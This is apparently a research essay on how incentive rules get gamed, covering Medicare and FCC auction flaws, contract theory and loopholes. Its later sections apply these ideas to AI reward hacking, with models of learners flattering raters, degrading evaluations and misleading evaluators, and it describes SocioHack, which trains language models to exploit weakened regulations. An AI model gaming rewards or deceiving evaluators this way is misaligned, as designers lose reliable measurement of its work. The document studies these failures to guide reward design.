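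Now suppose the supplier whose cost is 40 bids 5. The winning bids are 5, 10 and 20, so the price falls to the median, 10. The low bidder and the supplier whose cost is 20 both withdraw, and the only remaining winner just breaks even. The low bidder loses nothing by withdrawing, but its bid still counts toward the price. If the other bids were higher and the median were 60, the same low bid would win a contract with a profit of 20. The bid is a free option, like the bids in Australia's satellite-television auction, but an abandoned bid in Australia did not lower the price for everyone else.

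*The CMS Auction* (Merlob, Plott and Zhang, 2011) tested these rules on students at two American universities. CMS is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. In each round, 12 or 16 students each had one unit to sell, with a random cost between 100 and 1,000, and the buyer wanted seven units. Students could bid as little as 50, below any possible cost.

Every session began with an auction in which the winners received the lowest losing bid and had to deliver. For sellers with one unit each, that rule is strategy-proof for the same reason a second-price auction is. The students then played under versions of Medicare's rules. In the table, the competitive price is the cost of the eighth-cheapest seller, and efficiency is highest when the seven cheapest sellers supply all seven units.

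| Winners are paid | Can winners withdraw? | Sellers | Units bought, of 7 | Price, as share of competitive price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | No | 12 | 7 | 104% | 98% |
| Lowest losing bid | Yes | 12 | 5.8 | 84% | 88% |
| Median winning bid | No | 12 | 7 | 89% | 97% |
| Median winning bid, first set of rounds | Yes | 12 | 4.2 | 70% | 56% |
| Median winning bid, later set of rounds | Yes | 12 | 2.2 | 35% | 37% |
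| Median winning bid | Yes | 16 | 1.7 | 33% | 25% |
| Median winning bid, with a fee to bid | Yes | 16 | 3.8 | 60% | 60% |

Each of Medicare's rules did moderate damage alone, but together they did severe damage. In 138 rounds under both rules, the buyer got all seven units only three times, and in about one round in five it got none. The share of bids at or near the minimum rose from 12 percent in the first set of rounds to 26 percent in the second, when the students had more experience, so a shorter test would have made the design look better than it was. Experience may not fully explain the rise, because between the two sets the students played a version in which they could see each other's costs and bids, which may have taught them to bid low sooner.

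Merlob and colleagues also wondered whether students were bidding low out of malice, to reduce the price others received. When bidding carried a fee, the low bids disappeared, which suggests that students had made them mainly because they were free. But many sellers with medium or high costs then stayed out of the auction, and the buyer still got only about half of what it wanted.

### Why the low bids were rational

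Medicare had set minimum prices to keep out low bids it considered "irrational, infeasible". *Designed to Fail* (Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman, 2015) shows that these bids were neither foolish nor malicious, using a model in which a supplier that can withdraw for free earns as much from a bid below cost as from an honest one. Both bids win at the same price if that price is above the supplier's cost, and both earn nothing if it is below.

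Low bids also have practical advantages that the model leaves out. A supplier can wait to work out its costs until it knows the price, then choose the contracts that fit well together. If withdrawing costs the supplier anything, however, bidding below cost is a mistake again.

When bidders can withdraw freely, very many patterns of bidding are equilibria, including one in which everybody bids the minimum. Theory cannot predict which pattern will appear, so experiments are especially useful here.

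If suppliers cannot withdraw, a median-price auction can select expensive suppliers over cheap ones. An auction reliably picks the cheapest suppliers if those with higher costs always bid more. Cramton and colleagues derived an equation that such bidding would have to satisfy. With four suppliers, three winners and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation has a solution, but the price still falls below some winner's cost about 11 percent of the time. With twelve suppliers and seven winners, as in the laboratory, their calculations indicate that the equation has no suitable solution, so suppliers with higher costs would not always bid more.

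Cramton and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that the median rule is highly inefficient even when bids are binding. The experimental figures do not support that, since the buyer got all seven units and efficiency was 97 percent. But those figures probably overstate how well the rule would work in practice, because the students had to take part and deliver even at a loss, while a real supplier could stay away.

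### Trials of the wrong rule

Medicare ran its own trials in Florida and Texas between 1999 and 2002, and the savings led to a larger programme. The trials paid winners an average of the winning bids, adjusted upward. Medicare later switched to the median, so the trials showed that competitive bidding could save money but did not test the price rule it later used. The students' experiments came too late for the first auctions because Medicare had collected the bids in November 2009, nearly a year before the first experimental session. The new prices took effect in January 2011.

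Critics of the programme then tried out a replacement in a mock auction at the University of Maryland in April 2011. The 110 people who attended included equipment suppliers, government officials and auction experts. *An Auction for Medicare Durable Medical Equipment*, by Cramton, Gall and Sujarittanonta, describes the auction, which used a design that Cramton had proposed. In HME News' *How did we 'win' the mock auction?*, a participant recalls being paired with a health reporter and finishing as the most profitable company, though neither of them knew much about auctions.

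Their success could mean that the rules were easy to follow, which was one of the points of the exercise, or that the other teams didn't try very hard, since no one's business depended on the result. A mock auction shows whether people can use a rule, but without real stakes it is a weak test of whether they will exploit it.

### Laboratory results and actual prices

Ji used Medicare's payment records from 2009 to 2015 to compare areas that switched to auction prices with areas that kept the official price list. Prices fell by 45 percent, and the share of patients using the equipment fell by 11 percent. Lower prices should not make patients want less equipment, so Ji reads the two declines together as a sign that suppliers were unwilling to provide enough.

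The patients who went without equipment were no healthier than the rest, which suggests that suppliers had not limited their cuts to the least necessary equipment. These patients were more often older, non-white or on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. Patients leaving hospital also waited longer for equipment.

Ji obtained the suppliers' actual bids through a freedom of information request and used a model of bidding to estimate their costs. Auction prices were on average 6 percent below the level at which supply would have met demand. In the model, paying winners either the lowest losing bid or their own bids would have cut prices by about 43 percent without causing a shortage. The flawed rule therefore cut prices only slightly more than was possible without a shortage. The 6 percent estimate assumes that real bids reflected costs as they do in the model, which might not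 be true of bids that suppliers did not have to honor.

Some of the lost sales may have mattered less than Ji's results suggest. In *Getting the Price Right?*, Ding, Duggan and Starc studied machines that treat sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing. Prices fell by 44.8 percent but quantities fell by only 4.3 percent, and most of that fall in quantity was among patients for whom the machines were less clinically appropriate. NBER's *The Impact of Competitive Bidding in the Medicare Program* (2021) reports that quantities fell by 9.3 percent for a wider group of twelve devices, which is close to Ji's figure.

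The experiments correctly predicted that prices would be too low and some demand would go unmet, but greatly exaggerated both. In the laboratory, prices were 30 to 67 percent below the competitive level, and the buyer went without at least 40 percent of the units. One likely reason is that real suppliers had customers and businesses to protect, while students could withdraw without losing anything.

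Another reason, Cramton suggests, is that Medicare was quietly correcting its own auction. The agency decided how much each bidder could supply. If it counted only part of a bidder's stated capacity, it needed more winners, and the median rose. Cramton alleges that it discounted capacities until the price looked reasonable. The R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a failed 'auction' for Medicare supplies* makes the same accusation and adds that Medicare never revealed the quantities. If the critics are right, the rule looked better in the field than it was because officials adjusted the capacities, which the experiments did not include.

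### Medicare's later rules

Medicare eventually switched from paying the median winning bid to paying the highest. In the earlier example that price would be 30, the lowest at which all three winners would supply. CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, Supplies Competitive Bidding Program Updates* announces a partial reversal. In the next round, due to start by January 2028, the price will be the 75th percentile of the winning bids, so up to about a quarter of winners may receive less than they bid.

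The agency has also limited its own discretion. To set the number of contracts, it now counts the suppliers that each provided at least 3 percent of a category's main item and multiplies that number by 1.25, according to CMS's *Determining the Number of Contract Awards and Calculating a Single Payment Amount*. This gives ten contracts for glucose monitors and insulin pumps and three for back braces. The agency can add suppliers if needed to meet patients' demand, but this does not change the price.

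Bidders must now also post a bond, which they can forfeit if they refuse a contract. In 2026 CMS proposed raising the bond from $50,000 to $100,000 for products delivered remotely, to deter "disingenuous bids". CMS issued the final rule in July, and VGM's *CMS Makes Finalized Change to DMEPOS Competitive Bidding Program* quotes the agency as requiring only one such bond per bidder.

In theory, a bond should work better than the fee in the experiments because it penalises refusing a contract rather than bidding. But a fixed sum has the same weakness as Britain's capped deposits. A small supplier might fear losing $100,000, while a large one might consider it a reasonable price for the option to take or refuse a national contract.

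### Owners who held back television stations

In 2016 the FCC, the American airwaves regulator, began an auction to move spectrum from television to mobile internet. It bought licences from television stations in a reverse auction and sold the cleared spectrum to mobile companies. By the end of the auction in March 2017, the stations had received $10.1 billion and the mobile companies had paid $19.6 billion. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, call the auction "a triumph of modern market design" but argue that the FCC probably paid more than it needed to.

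The reverse auction opened with high offers to the stations and lowered them each round. A station could drop out at any point and stay on the air, but the FCC then had to find it a channel that did not interfere with others. After each departure, a program checked whether a channel was still available for each remaining station. If none was available for a station, its price stopped falling and it sold at that price. The calculations were so demanding that the FCC sometimes had to pause the auction to let the program finish.

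The main theoretical analysis of this design, by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, assumes that each bidder has only one station to sell. An owner then does best to stay in until the price falls to what the station is worth to it, whatever the others do. Even a group of owners cannot all do better by bidding differently. But many owners had several stations, and such an owner can accept a loss on one station if it gains more on another.

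Doraszelski and colleagues give an example with three stations, worth 500, 300 and 100 to their owners, and room for only one to stay on the air. One firm owns the stations worth 300 and 100. The price starts at 900. If the owners bid honestly, the station worth 500 drops out when the price falls to 500, and the other two sell for 500 each, so the firm makes a profit of 600.

If the firm withholds its station worth 300 from the start, the other two sell immediately for 900 each. The firm now makes a profit of 800 from a single sale. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 for the same number of licences, and the station worth 500 goes off the air while the one worth 300 stays on.

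To estimate the effect nationally, Doraszelski and colleagues used data on revenues and past sales to value 1,670 stations, then simulated the auction with honest bidding and with owners who could withhold stations. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4 percent at the FCC's initial target for clearing spectrum and by 13.5 percent at the lower target it finally met. The 13.5 percent increase required owners to withhold only about 29 stations. Owners of single stations, who had bid honestly, gained almost as much as the others.

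The private equity firm NRJ owned two stations in Philadelphia, one worth about $15 million and the other $0.2 million. The FCC based its offers on a station's audience and how hard the station was to fit into the remaining TV channels, so in one simulated outcome even the less valuable station would have sold for about $41 million. Withholding it raised the payment for the other station by about $52 million. NRJ gained only $11 million, while the FCC's total bill in Philadelphia rose by $539 million.

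The behaviour of private equity firms in the real auction fits this account. They bought stations after the FCC announced its plans, then sold 40 percent of them in the auction and another 54 percent soon afterward. They usually made large profits on the stations they sold in the auction and lost money on those they sold later. One would expect this if they had bought some stations to withhold them, though failed speculation could also explain some of the losses.

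The simulated percentages are uncertain because the model predicted total payments of $2.8 billion, while the actual total was $10.1 billion. One reason for the gap is that the model assumed every eligible station would take part, when only about 54 percent did. With the actual participants, the prediction rises to $4.8 billion. Doraszelski and colleagues believe their assumptions understate the effect of withholding, partly because they allowed owners to coordinate stations only within one local market. The example shows that owners had an incentive to withhold stations, but the model's error is too large to determine exactly how much withholding cost.

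The data needed to value stations were available before the auction, and newspapers and a member of Congress had drawn attention to the speculators years earlier. Designers could therefore have tested the one-station assumption in advance, although the full simulation took a huge amount of computing. Britain's team had tested common ownership because the Vodafone takeover forced it to.

Doraszelski and colleagues also simulated a rule change that would stop an owner from withdrawing only the stations least likely to earn large payments. It removed 71 to 89 percent of the increase. In training, a similar problem could arise if a designer checks the reward for each task separately but the learner is trained on the total. The learner might then do badly on one task because that raises its reward on another.

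### What tests catch and what they miss

Laboratory tests are good at exposing flaws that an ordinary person can find in an hour or two for modest pay. The students needed no training to discover that bidding low cost them nothing. Binmore and Klemperer think that a few trials, or careful thought, would also have exposed the flaw in Turkey's licence sale. That seems likely, because the profitable bid followed directly from the rules. Tests are also good for showing which of two rules works better under the same conditions, even when the measured difference is too large or too small.

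Laboratory experiments are much worse at revealing exploits that depend on something the experimenter has fixed. A laboratory bidder usually cannot merge with a rival, buy a second station or threaten a lawsuit. The partnerships that spoiled the Dutch 3G sale formed before the auction opened, so an experiment that began with a set list of bidders would have missed them, however much it paid participants. Simulations are limited in the same way because they search only the strategies programmed into them. Doraszelski and colleagues, for example, let owners choose only between an honest bid and complete withdrawal for each station.

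A laboratory test is stronger evidence when it exposes a flaw in a rule than when it finds none. If students can make an auction fail within an hour, the rule has a flaw, even if real firms would exploit it less. Finding no flaw shows only that these participants, with these options and this much to gain, did not discover one. AI systems used as test bidders could search harder than students, but they would still miss any move that the test does not allow.

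## Theory: when simple, robust or secret rules resist gaming

Unlike a laboratory test, a theorem can cover moves that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Economists have worked out when a rule resists gaming because it is simple, allows for unknown behaviour, or is partly secret. But most of their results concern paid workers, and a learner in training differs from a paid worker in ways that can violate a theorem's assumptions. Garrido-Merchán proposes carrying a result from one field to another only if the two models have the same solutions, because models can look alike and still behave differently.

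### Effort moves to what the rule scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. When effort on one task leaves less for the rest, paying more for a measurable task draws effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. The employer may then do best to offer weak incentives on every task, even the easily measured ones.

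*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang, adapts this result to AI systems. Wang and Huang assume that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation leaves out at least one of them, that training shifts the learner's effort toward what the evaluation covers, and that effort is limited. The learner then behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

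- a quality that the reward covers: λr + (1 − λ)w
- a quality that the reward leaves out: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's value to the designer and r is the reward given for it. λ is the share of the learner's motive that comes from the score, and the rest comes from goals it shares with the designer. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

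Suppose a programming task has two qualities, whether the code runs and whether anyone can maintain it. Each is worth 1 per unit to the designer, but the reward gives 1 per unit for the first and nothing for the second. The learner divides one unit of effort between them, and effort e on a quality produces 2√e units of it, so returns diminish. An even split is best for the designer and gives a total value of 2.83.

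If λ is 0.5, the learner gives the first quality a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, it maximizes its weighted total by making effort proportional to the square of each weight, so it splits its effort 0.8 to 0.2. The total value is then 2.68, about 5 percent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, the weights are 1 and 0.1, the split is 0.99 to 0.01, and the total value is about 23 percent below the best possible.

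Wang and Huang prove the general version. Under their assumptions, a quality that the reward leaves out never gets more effort than the designer would want, and the total value always falls short of the best possible. The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which may be as small as the 5 percent in the example.

They also argue that combining every quality into a single score makes matters worse, but their own formulas don't support this. If the score were the sum of the two qualities, the learner would choose the even split. The damage comes from qualities that have no effect on the score, or the wrong effect, however many numbers the evaluator produces.

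A second theorem concerns AI systems that use software tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten tools and 4,950 for a hundred. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking then gets worse without limit, but that conclusion needs another assumption. The table extends the programming example to more qualities, all equally valuable, with a reward that covers only one of them and λ at 0.9.

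| Number of qualities | Loss if the reward pays as much as one quality is worth | Loss if it pays as much as all of them together are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 26% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% |
| 100 | 23% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 96% |

In the middle column, the weight the learner itself gives to hundreds of other qualities eventually exceeds the influence of the reward for one quality. In the right-hand column, the reward's influence grows as fast as that of everything else. The right-hand column is probably closer to real training, where one reward drives all the learning, but the theorem does not prove this.

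The model is still useful in practice, because a designer can often inspect a reward model and calculate how strongly it responds to each quality. Dividing the learner's weight on a quality by the designer's weight gives an index of where effort will go. For example, if the people rating answers cannot tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will reward pleasing answers too much, and the index predicts flattery. The designer has to compare the index across qualities. In the programming example, the first quality gets 0.8 of the effort even though its index is exactly 1, meaning the two weights are equal, because the index for the other quality is only 0.5.

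The two remedies are to score more qualities and to train the learner to share more of the designer's goals. Wang and Huang call these complements but support the claim only with an intuition. In the example they are closer to substitutes, because scoring the second quality as well would remove a loss of 23 percent when λ is 0.9 but only 5 percent when λ is 0.5. Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken incentives corresponds to lowering λ, which has no downside here because total effort is fixed. In practice, an employee on a flat wage might work less, and a weak reward might teach a learner too little.

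All of these results assume that the learner cannot affect the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a learner will also put effort into making its work harder to judge, and that further capability could then leave the designer worse off. They reason that as a learner becomes more capable, it uses up the easy gains from doing the work and then gains more from degrading the evaluation. They have not proved that such a threshold exists in general. The simulated robot hand that seemed to hold an object by hovering in front of it suggests that misleading an evaluator doesn't take much capability.

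### A guarantee against unknown actions

In the multi-task model, the designer knows every action the participant can take. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption. The designer pays the participant according to output and knows at least one action the participant could take, but there may be others the designer has never considered. The designer therefore judges each contract by its worst possible result.

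A linear contract gives the participant a fixed share α of the output. Let V be the participant's expected profit from the best known action, after paying its cost. Whatever else the participant can do, it will choose an action that earns at least V. No action has a negative cost, so its expected pay must also be at least V. For every α that the participant receives, the designer keeps 1 − α. Therefore:

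designer's expected profit ≥ V(1 − α)/α

Suppose a known action produces 100 at a cost of 25. With a share of 0.5, the participant earns 50 − 25 = 25, and the formula guarantees the designer 25. The worst case is an unknown action that costs nothing and produces just over 50. The participant would prefer this action because it earns them slightly more than 25, and the designer would be left with about 25.

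| Participant's share | Participant's profit from the known action | Designer's guarantee | Designer's profit if no other action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 13.8 | 20 |

The best share is the square root of cost divided by output, which is 0.5 here. A designer who was sure that no other action existed would offer 0.25 and keep 75. With a share of 0.5, the designer keeps 50 from the same action, so protection against unknown actions costs 25.

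Carroll proves that no other fixed contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. Suppose the designer instead pays a bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 60. If the participant takes the known action, the bonus costs the designer the same as a half share. But the participant might have a free action that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. That action would earn the participant just over 25 on average and leave the designer with about 5.

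The proof starts from any contract and finds its worst case. A straight line through that point gives the least the designer can keep for each amount it pays. Carroll then replaces the contract with one that follows the line. The new contract pays at least as much as the old one at every level of output, so neither the participant's minimum profit nor the designer's guarantee falls.

The result depends on the participant never having to pay the designer. Otherwise the designer could sell the participant the whole output in advance for 75 and face no risk. The result also requires that harmful actions bring the participant little private benefit. If an unknown action could earn the participant up to 24 on the side, for instance from stolen materials, the best share would rise to 0.7 and the guarantee would fall to 9. With a possible private benefit of 75, no contract could guarantee the designer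 anything. Allowing for a single unknown action leads to the same answer as allowing for a vast range of them, provided that the single action could be very different from the known ones.

In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) show what a designer gives up by using a linear contract. In their example, a project can be worth 0, 1 or 7. Moderate effort costs 1 and leads to 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and leads to 7 with probability 5/6 and to 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 if the project is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. It earns the designer 3.5 on average, while no linear contract earns more than 3.

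Carroll's worst-case standard reverses the ranking in this example. Under the contract that pays only for the top result, a free action that achieved it just over one time in six would tempt the participant and leave the designer with about 0.67. A half share guarantees the designer 1. Dütting and colleagues add that optimal contracts are often hard to interpret, may pay less for a better result, and depend on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities. However, with n possible actions, the optimal contract can earn the designer up to n times as much as the best linear one.

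Linear contracts are also easier to improve by trial and error. The survey reports that over a million rounds, with rewards of at most 1 and ignoring constant factors, a designer learning which linear contract works best loses an average of about 0.01 per round. For unrestricted contracts with ten possible results, no method can guarantee an average loss below about 0.3. With a linear contract, paying a slightly larger share than necessary costs the designer only slightly more.

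### When the score is only a proxy

Carroll's guarantee applies only when pay depends on the output the designer actually receives, so it doesn't cover a proxy reward. Suppose the designer pays half of a score instead of half of the output, and the known action produces 100 of each at a cost of 25. The participant might also have a free action that scores 100 and produces nothing, as when a student copies the homework. The participant would then earn 50 after costs instead of 25, and the designer would pay 50 and receive no output.

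The guarantee depends on how tightly the designer can limit the error in the score. In the example, the designer still gets at least 15 if the score can never exceed the true output by more than 10. Nobody had such a limit for the boat in CoastRunners, which could keep collecting points without getting closer to the finish.

Training also removes the problem that the linear contract was meant to solve, which is how much of its own output an employer should pay out. A reward designer gives up nothing by granting a reward, so a designer who could measure true output would use all of it as the reward, and the learner would then aim at exactly what the designer wants. Carroll's theorem assumes that output can be measured, but measuring it is the problem that reward designers have. The theorem's warning about thresholds still applies, because a learner that gets the same reward for 60 as for 100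 has no reason to go beyond 60, even if the measurement is perfect.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether an imperfect proxy can ever be safe. They call a proxy hackable if the learner could raise the proxy and lower the true reward by changing its behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot has two rooms to clean each day, and the proxy gives a reward only if the robot finishes both.

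| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean both rooms | 10 | 1 |
| Always clean one room | 5 | 0 |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 |
| Clean both on 40% of days and neither on the rest | 4 | 0.4 |

If the robot can choose only among the first three behaviours, the proxy is unhackable. It gives one clean room the same score as none, but no change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Adding the fourth behaviour makes the proxy hackable. A robot that switches from always cleaning one room to cleaning both on some days raises the proxy from 0 to 0.4 while the true reward drops from 5 to 4.

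Skalse and colleagues prove that when a learner can mix its behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards never varies. This is because each reward is a weighted sum of how often the learner does each thing, and unless two such sums rise in the same direction, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If the learner has only a finite list of behaviours, some imperfect proxies are unhackable.

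Training can still end well when a proxy is hackable in this sense. The cleaning robot, for example, gets the highest proxy reward by cleaning both rooms every day, which is also what the designer wants. The theorem only rules out treating every rise in a proxy score as an improvement. Restricting what the learner can do might make a proxy safe, but a designer would have to know the full list of behaviours to be sure, and Carroll's designer does not.

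### Short, easy to understand and robust

People who recommend simple rules may mean different things by "simple". They may mean that a rule is short, that it is easy enough to understand that participants can readily see their best move, or that it is robust, so it still works when participants do something the designer did not foresee. Rules often have some of these properties but not others.

| Rule | Short | Easy to see the best move | Robust |
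|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's reserve price for its second mobile licence | Yes | Yes, including the harmful one | No |
| Second-price sealed-bid auction of one item | Yes | No | Against a lone bidder's misreporting, but not against collusion |
| The American auction that bought television licences | No | Yes, for the owner of one station | No, because owners of several stations could withhold some |
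| A share of true output | Yes | Usually | Yes, under Carroll's conditions |

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why people get the second-price auction wrong even though honest bidding is always best. A bidder who values an item at 10 and bids 10 might lose and gain nothing. If the bidder bids 12, they might win at a price near zero and gain almost 10. To see that 12 is never the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately against each bid a rival might make.

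A bidder in an ascending auction does not need this reasoning. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the bidder. When the price is 8, leaving earns nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at 10 cannot lose money. When the price reaches 10, leaving earns nothing, and staying cannot earn more. Li calls a rule obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could first depart from honest play, the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. Li proves that a participant who cannot reason case by case can recognise honest play as best under these rules and no others. In Li's laboratory experiments, people made fewer mistakes when honest play was obviously best.

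This kind of simplicity prevents confusion rather than exploitation. A bidder acting alone gains nothing by misreporting in either auction, and the ascending format only makes that easier to see. A learner that can compare all the cases, or try millions of bids, should learn to bid honestly in both. Obviousness may matter more for a weaker learner, or for a language model that has picked up people's habits from its training text.

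Rules that are hard to understand may have protected designers from gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex pay schemes chose effort levels further from the most profitable ones than people facing simple schemes did. If complexity weakens people's response to intended incentives, it probably weakens their response to loopholes too. A learner can respond to a reward without understanding the rule behind it, so a designer cannot count on this protection in training.

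A short rule still helps the designer, who has fewer clauses and interactions between them to check. California's make-whole formula was long and hard to understand, and its auditors missed a flaw that traders found. But if a designer shortens a rule by leaving out qualities that matter, Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts that effort will shift away from those qualities.

### Hiding the weights

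Students who don't know which questions will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument for civil service exams in 1830, and others have since applied it to hospitals and universities. The magazine U.S. News, for example, published the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test score, and by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

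Ederer and colleagues studied when secrecy about the weights helps. In their model, a participant has two tasks, one of which takes it more effort. The participant knows which, but the designer does not, and the designer wants both tasks done. If the designer publishes a rule with equal weights, the participant puts all its effort into the easier task. Offering a choice of published linear rules doesn't solve the problem. To get a participant to work on both tasks, a rule must pay more for the task that participant finds harder. But such a rule is even more attractive to a participant who finds that task easier, and who will then do only that task.

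The secret version uses a coin toss to decide which task counts for more, and the participant learns the result only after doing the work. A participant who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. The table applies the formulas to a case where one task takes 1.2 times as much effort as the other and only the task the coin selects earns any pay.

| Participant's aversion to risk | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
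|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | All | None |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Under a secret rule, the designer must pay the participant for bearing extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better if the designer already knows which task the participant finds easier, if the participant is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the designer cares less about balance than the participant does about avoiding the harder task. Secrecy works best when the two tasks are almost equally hard, because splitting work between them then takes little extra effort.

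Like the insurance argument for skewed bidding, the case for secrecy assumes risk aversion, but a learner trained to raise its average reward is indifferent to risk. Tossing a coin to decide which of two tasks to reward gives such a learner the same incentive as a published rule that weights each task by one half, so it puts all its effort into the easier one. Fixed secret weights can also fail in training, because the learner is scored after every attempt and can gradually adapt to the weights without seeing them.

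A reward designer can also get balance more directly by rewarding the lower of the two scores. The learner then gains nothing from raising one score above the other. Ederer and colleagues accept that a sufficiently complicated published contract could always do better than their coin toss. They set such contracts aside because people would find them hard to understand, but this matters little when the participant is a learner. However, rewarding the lower score gives the learner no reason to improve a quality that no score measures.

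Randomness can help even when the participant knows the result of the draw before acting. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that a designer worried about unknown actions can improve on Carroll's best contract by choosing at random among linear ones. In the earlier example, with a known output of 100 and a cost of 25, suppose the designer tosses a coin to choose between shares of 0.5 and 0.6. The worst case for a fixed half share was a free action that produces 50, but a participant who draws 0.6 would no longer choose it. The new worst case is a free action that produces about 58. The designer then keeps about 29 if the share is 0.5 and about 23 if it is 0.6, for an average of 26.25 instead of 25.

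The toss raises the guarantee because no single unknown action is the worst for both shares. This works only if the participant sees the result before acting. Otherwise, a risk-neutral participant would respond to the average share of 0.55, and the guarantee would fall to 24.5.

### Why old loopholes return

California once required motorcyclists to wear helmets, and some riders complied by strapping the helmets to their arms. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke until it found one of them tapping a single key while she ate lunch at her desk. Legislators rewrote the helmet law and Lincoln Electric went back to fixed wages, but others keep making similar mistakes. Jehiel and Newman (2009) ask in *Loopholes* why organisations do not learn to avoid them.

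Their explanation is that a rule without loopholes hides the behaviour it prevents. In their model, each new manager watches a few workers in other organisations before writing a contract. The manager can see whether those workers cheat but cannot see their contracts. When a worker is honest, the manager cannot tell whether cheating is impossible or a strict contract prevents it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict contract always earns 15, while a loose one earns 16 if cheating is impossible and nothing if it is possible. The loose contract is worthwhile only if the manager is at least 15/16, or about 94 percent, sure that cheating is impossible. A manager who starts out 90 percent sure sees one honest worker. The chance of seeing an honest worker is one half if cheating is possible and half of all contracts are strict, and 100 percent if cheating is impossible. By Bayes' rule,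 the manager's confidence rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 94.7 percent, so the manager chooses the loose contract. If cheating is in fact possible, the worker cheats, and the next manager who sees it returns to a strict contract.

In this story, the loophole never disappears, even though nobody is careless. When cheating is possible and each manager watches one worker, half of all contracts have a loophole in the long run. The share falls to 38 percent if each manager watches two workers, 16 percent with ten, and about 3 percent with a hundred. If managers look only at current cases, they may all swing together between loose and strict contracts. Also looking at past cases dampens these swings.

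Managers can also make the opposite mistake and guard against cheating that could not happen. If every manager starts out suspicious and writes a strict contract, nobody finds out whether the cheating was possible, and they may all keep paying to prevent it. When there are several ways to cheat, managers can add a clause for each one they discover. Once the clauses have removed all signs of cheating, a new manager may go back to a simple contract and start the cycle again.

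Auction history includes at least one such repetition. Medicare let winning bidders withdraw without penalty long after Australia's sale of satellite-television licences had shown the danger. This is weak evidence for Jehiel and Newman's model, because officials who had never heard of the Australian case would have made the same mistake. The model also assumes that managers know every way a worker might cheat and are unsure only which ones are possible. It is therefore better at explaining how organisations forget a loophole than how a new one, such as JP Morgan's midnight bids, surprises them.

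*Loopholes in Complex Contracts* models surprises with a genetic algorithm, a program that builds new contracts by combining terms from earlier ones that performed well. In the model, loopholes arise as a by-product of learning from experience, because a term that performed well in past contracts may never have been tested in the situation where it fails. One of the paper's cases is the clothing retailer J. Crew. In 2016, according to a summary on the website Private Law Theory, the company used a loophole involving "unrestricted subsidiaries" in its debt contract to move $250 million of collateral out of its lenders' reach. Lenders who forbade such subsidiaries might have given up efficiency gains, but allowing them made unintended uses possible.

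Public records would reduce forgetting, since a new designer could look up which clauses had once stopped a real abuse. Jehiel and Newman suggest it would be even better if a few organisations tried loose contracts and reported the results to everyone else, though they note that the trials would be costly for those that ran them. An AI developer can run such a trial much more cheaply by removing one clause from a reward function in a separate training run, checking whether the learner exploits the gap, and then discarding the trained model.

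## Experiments with language models inside human rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of trial on 32 real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets. They removed patches that institutions had added over the years and trained a language model to score well under the older version, without telling it to look for loopholes. Their collection, SocioHack, also contains 40 invented rule systems.

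### How SocioHack trains a model

In each rule system, the learner reads the regulation, its role and a list of what earns or loses points. In the airline example, it plays a traveller who earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the right city. The learner then writes a plan in ordinary prose.

A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulates what would happen by matching the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, applying written rules about their effects and adding up the points. The learner sees neither the list nor the rules about effects, so it cannot succeed by trying every combination of the listed actions.

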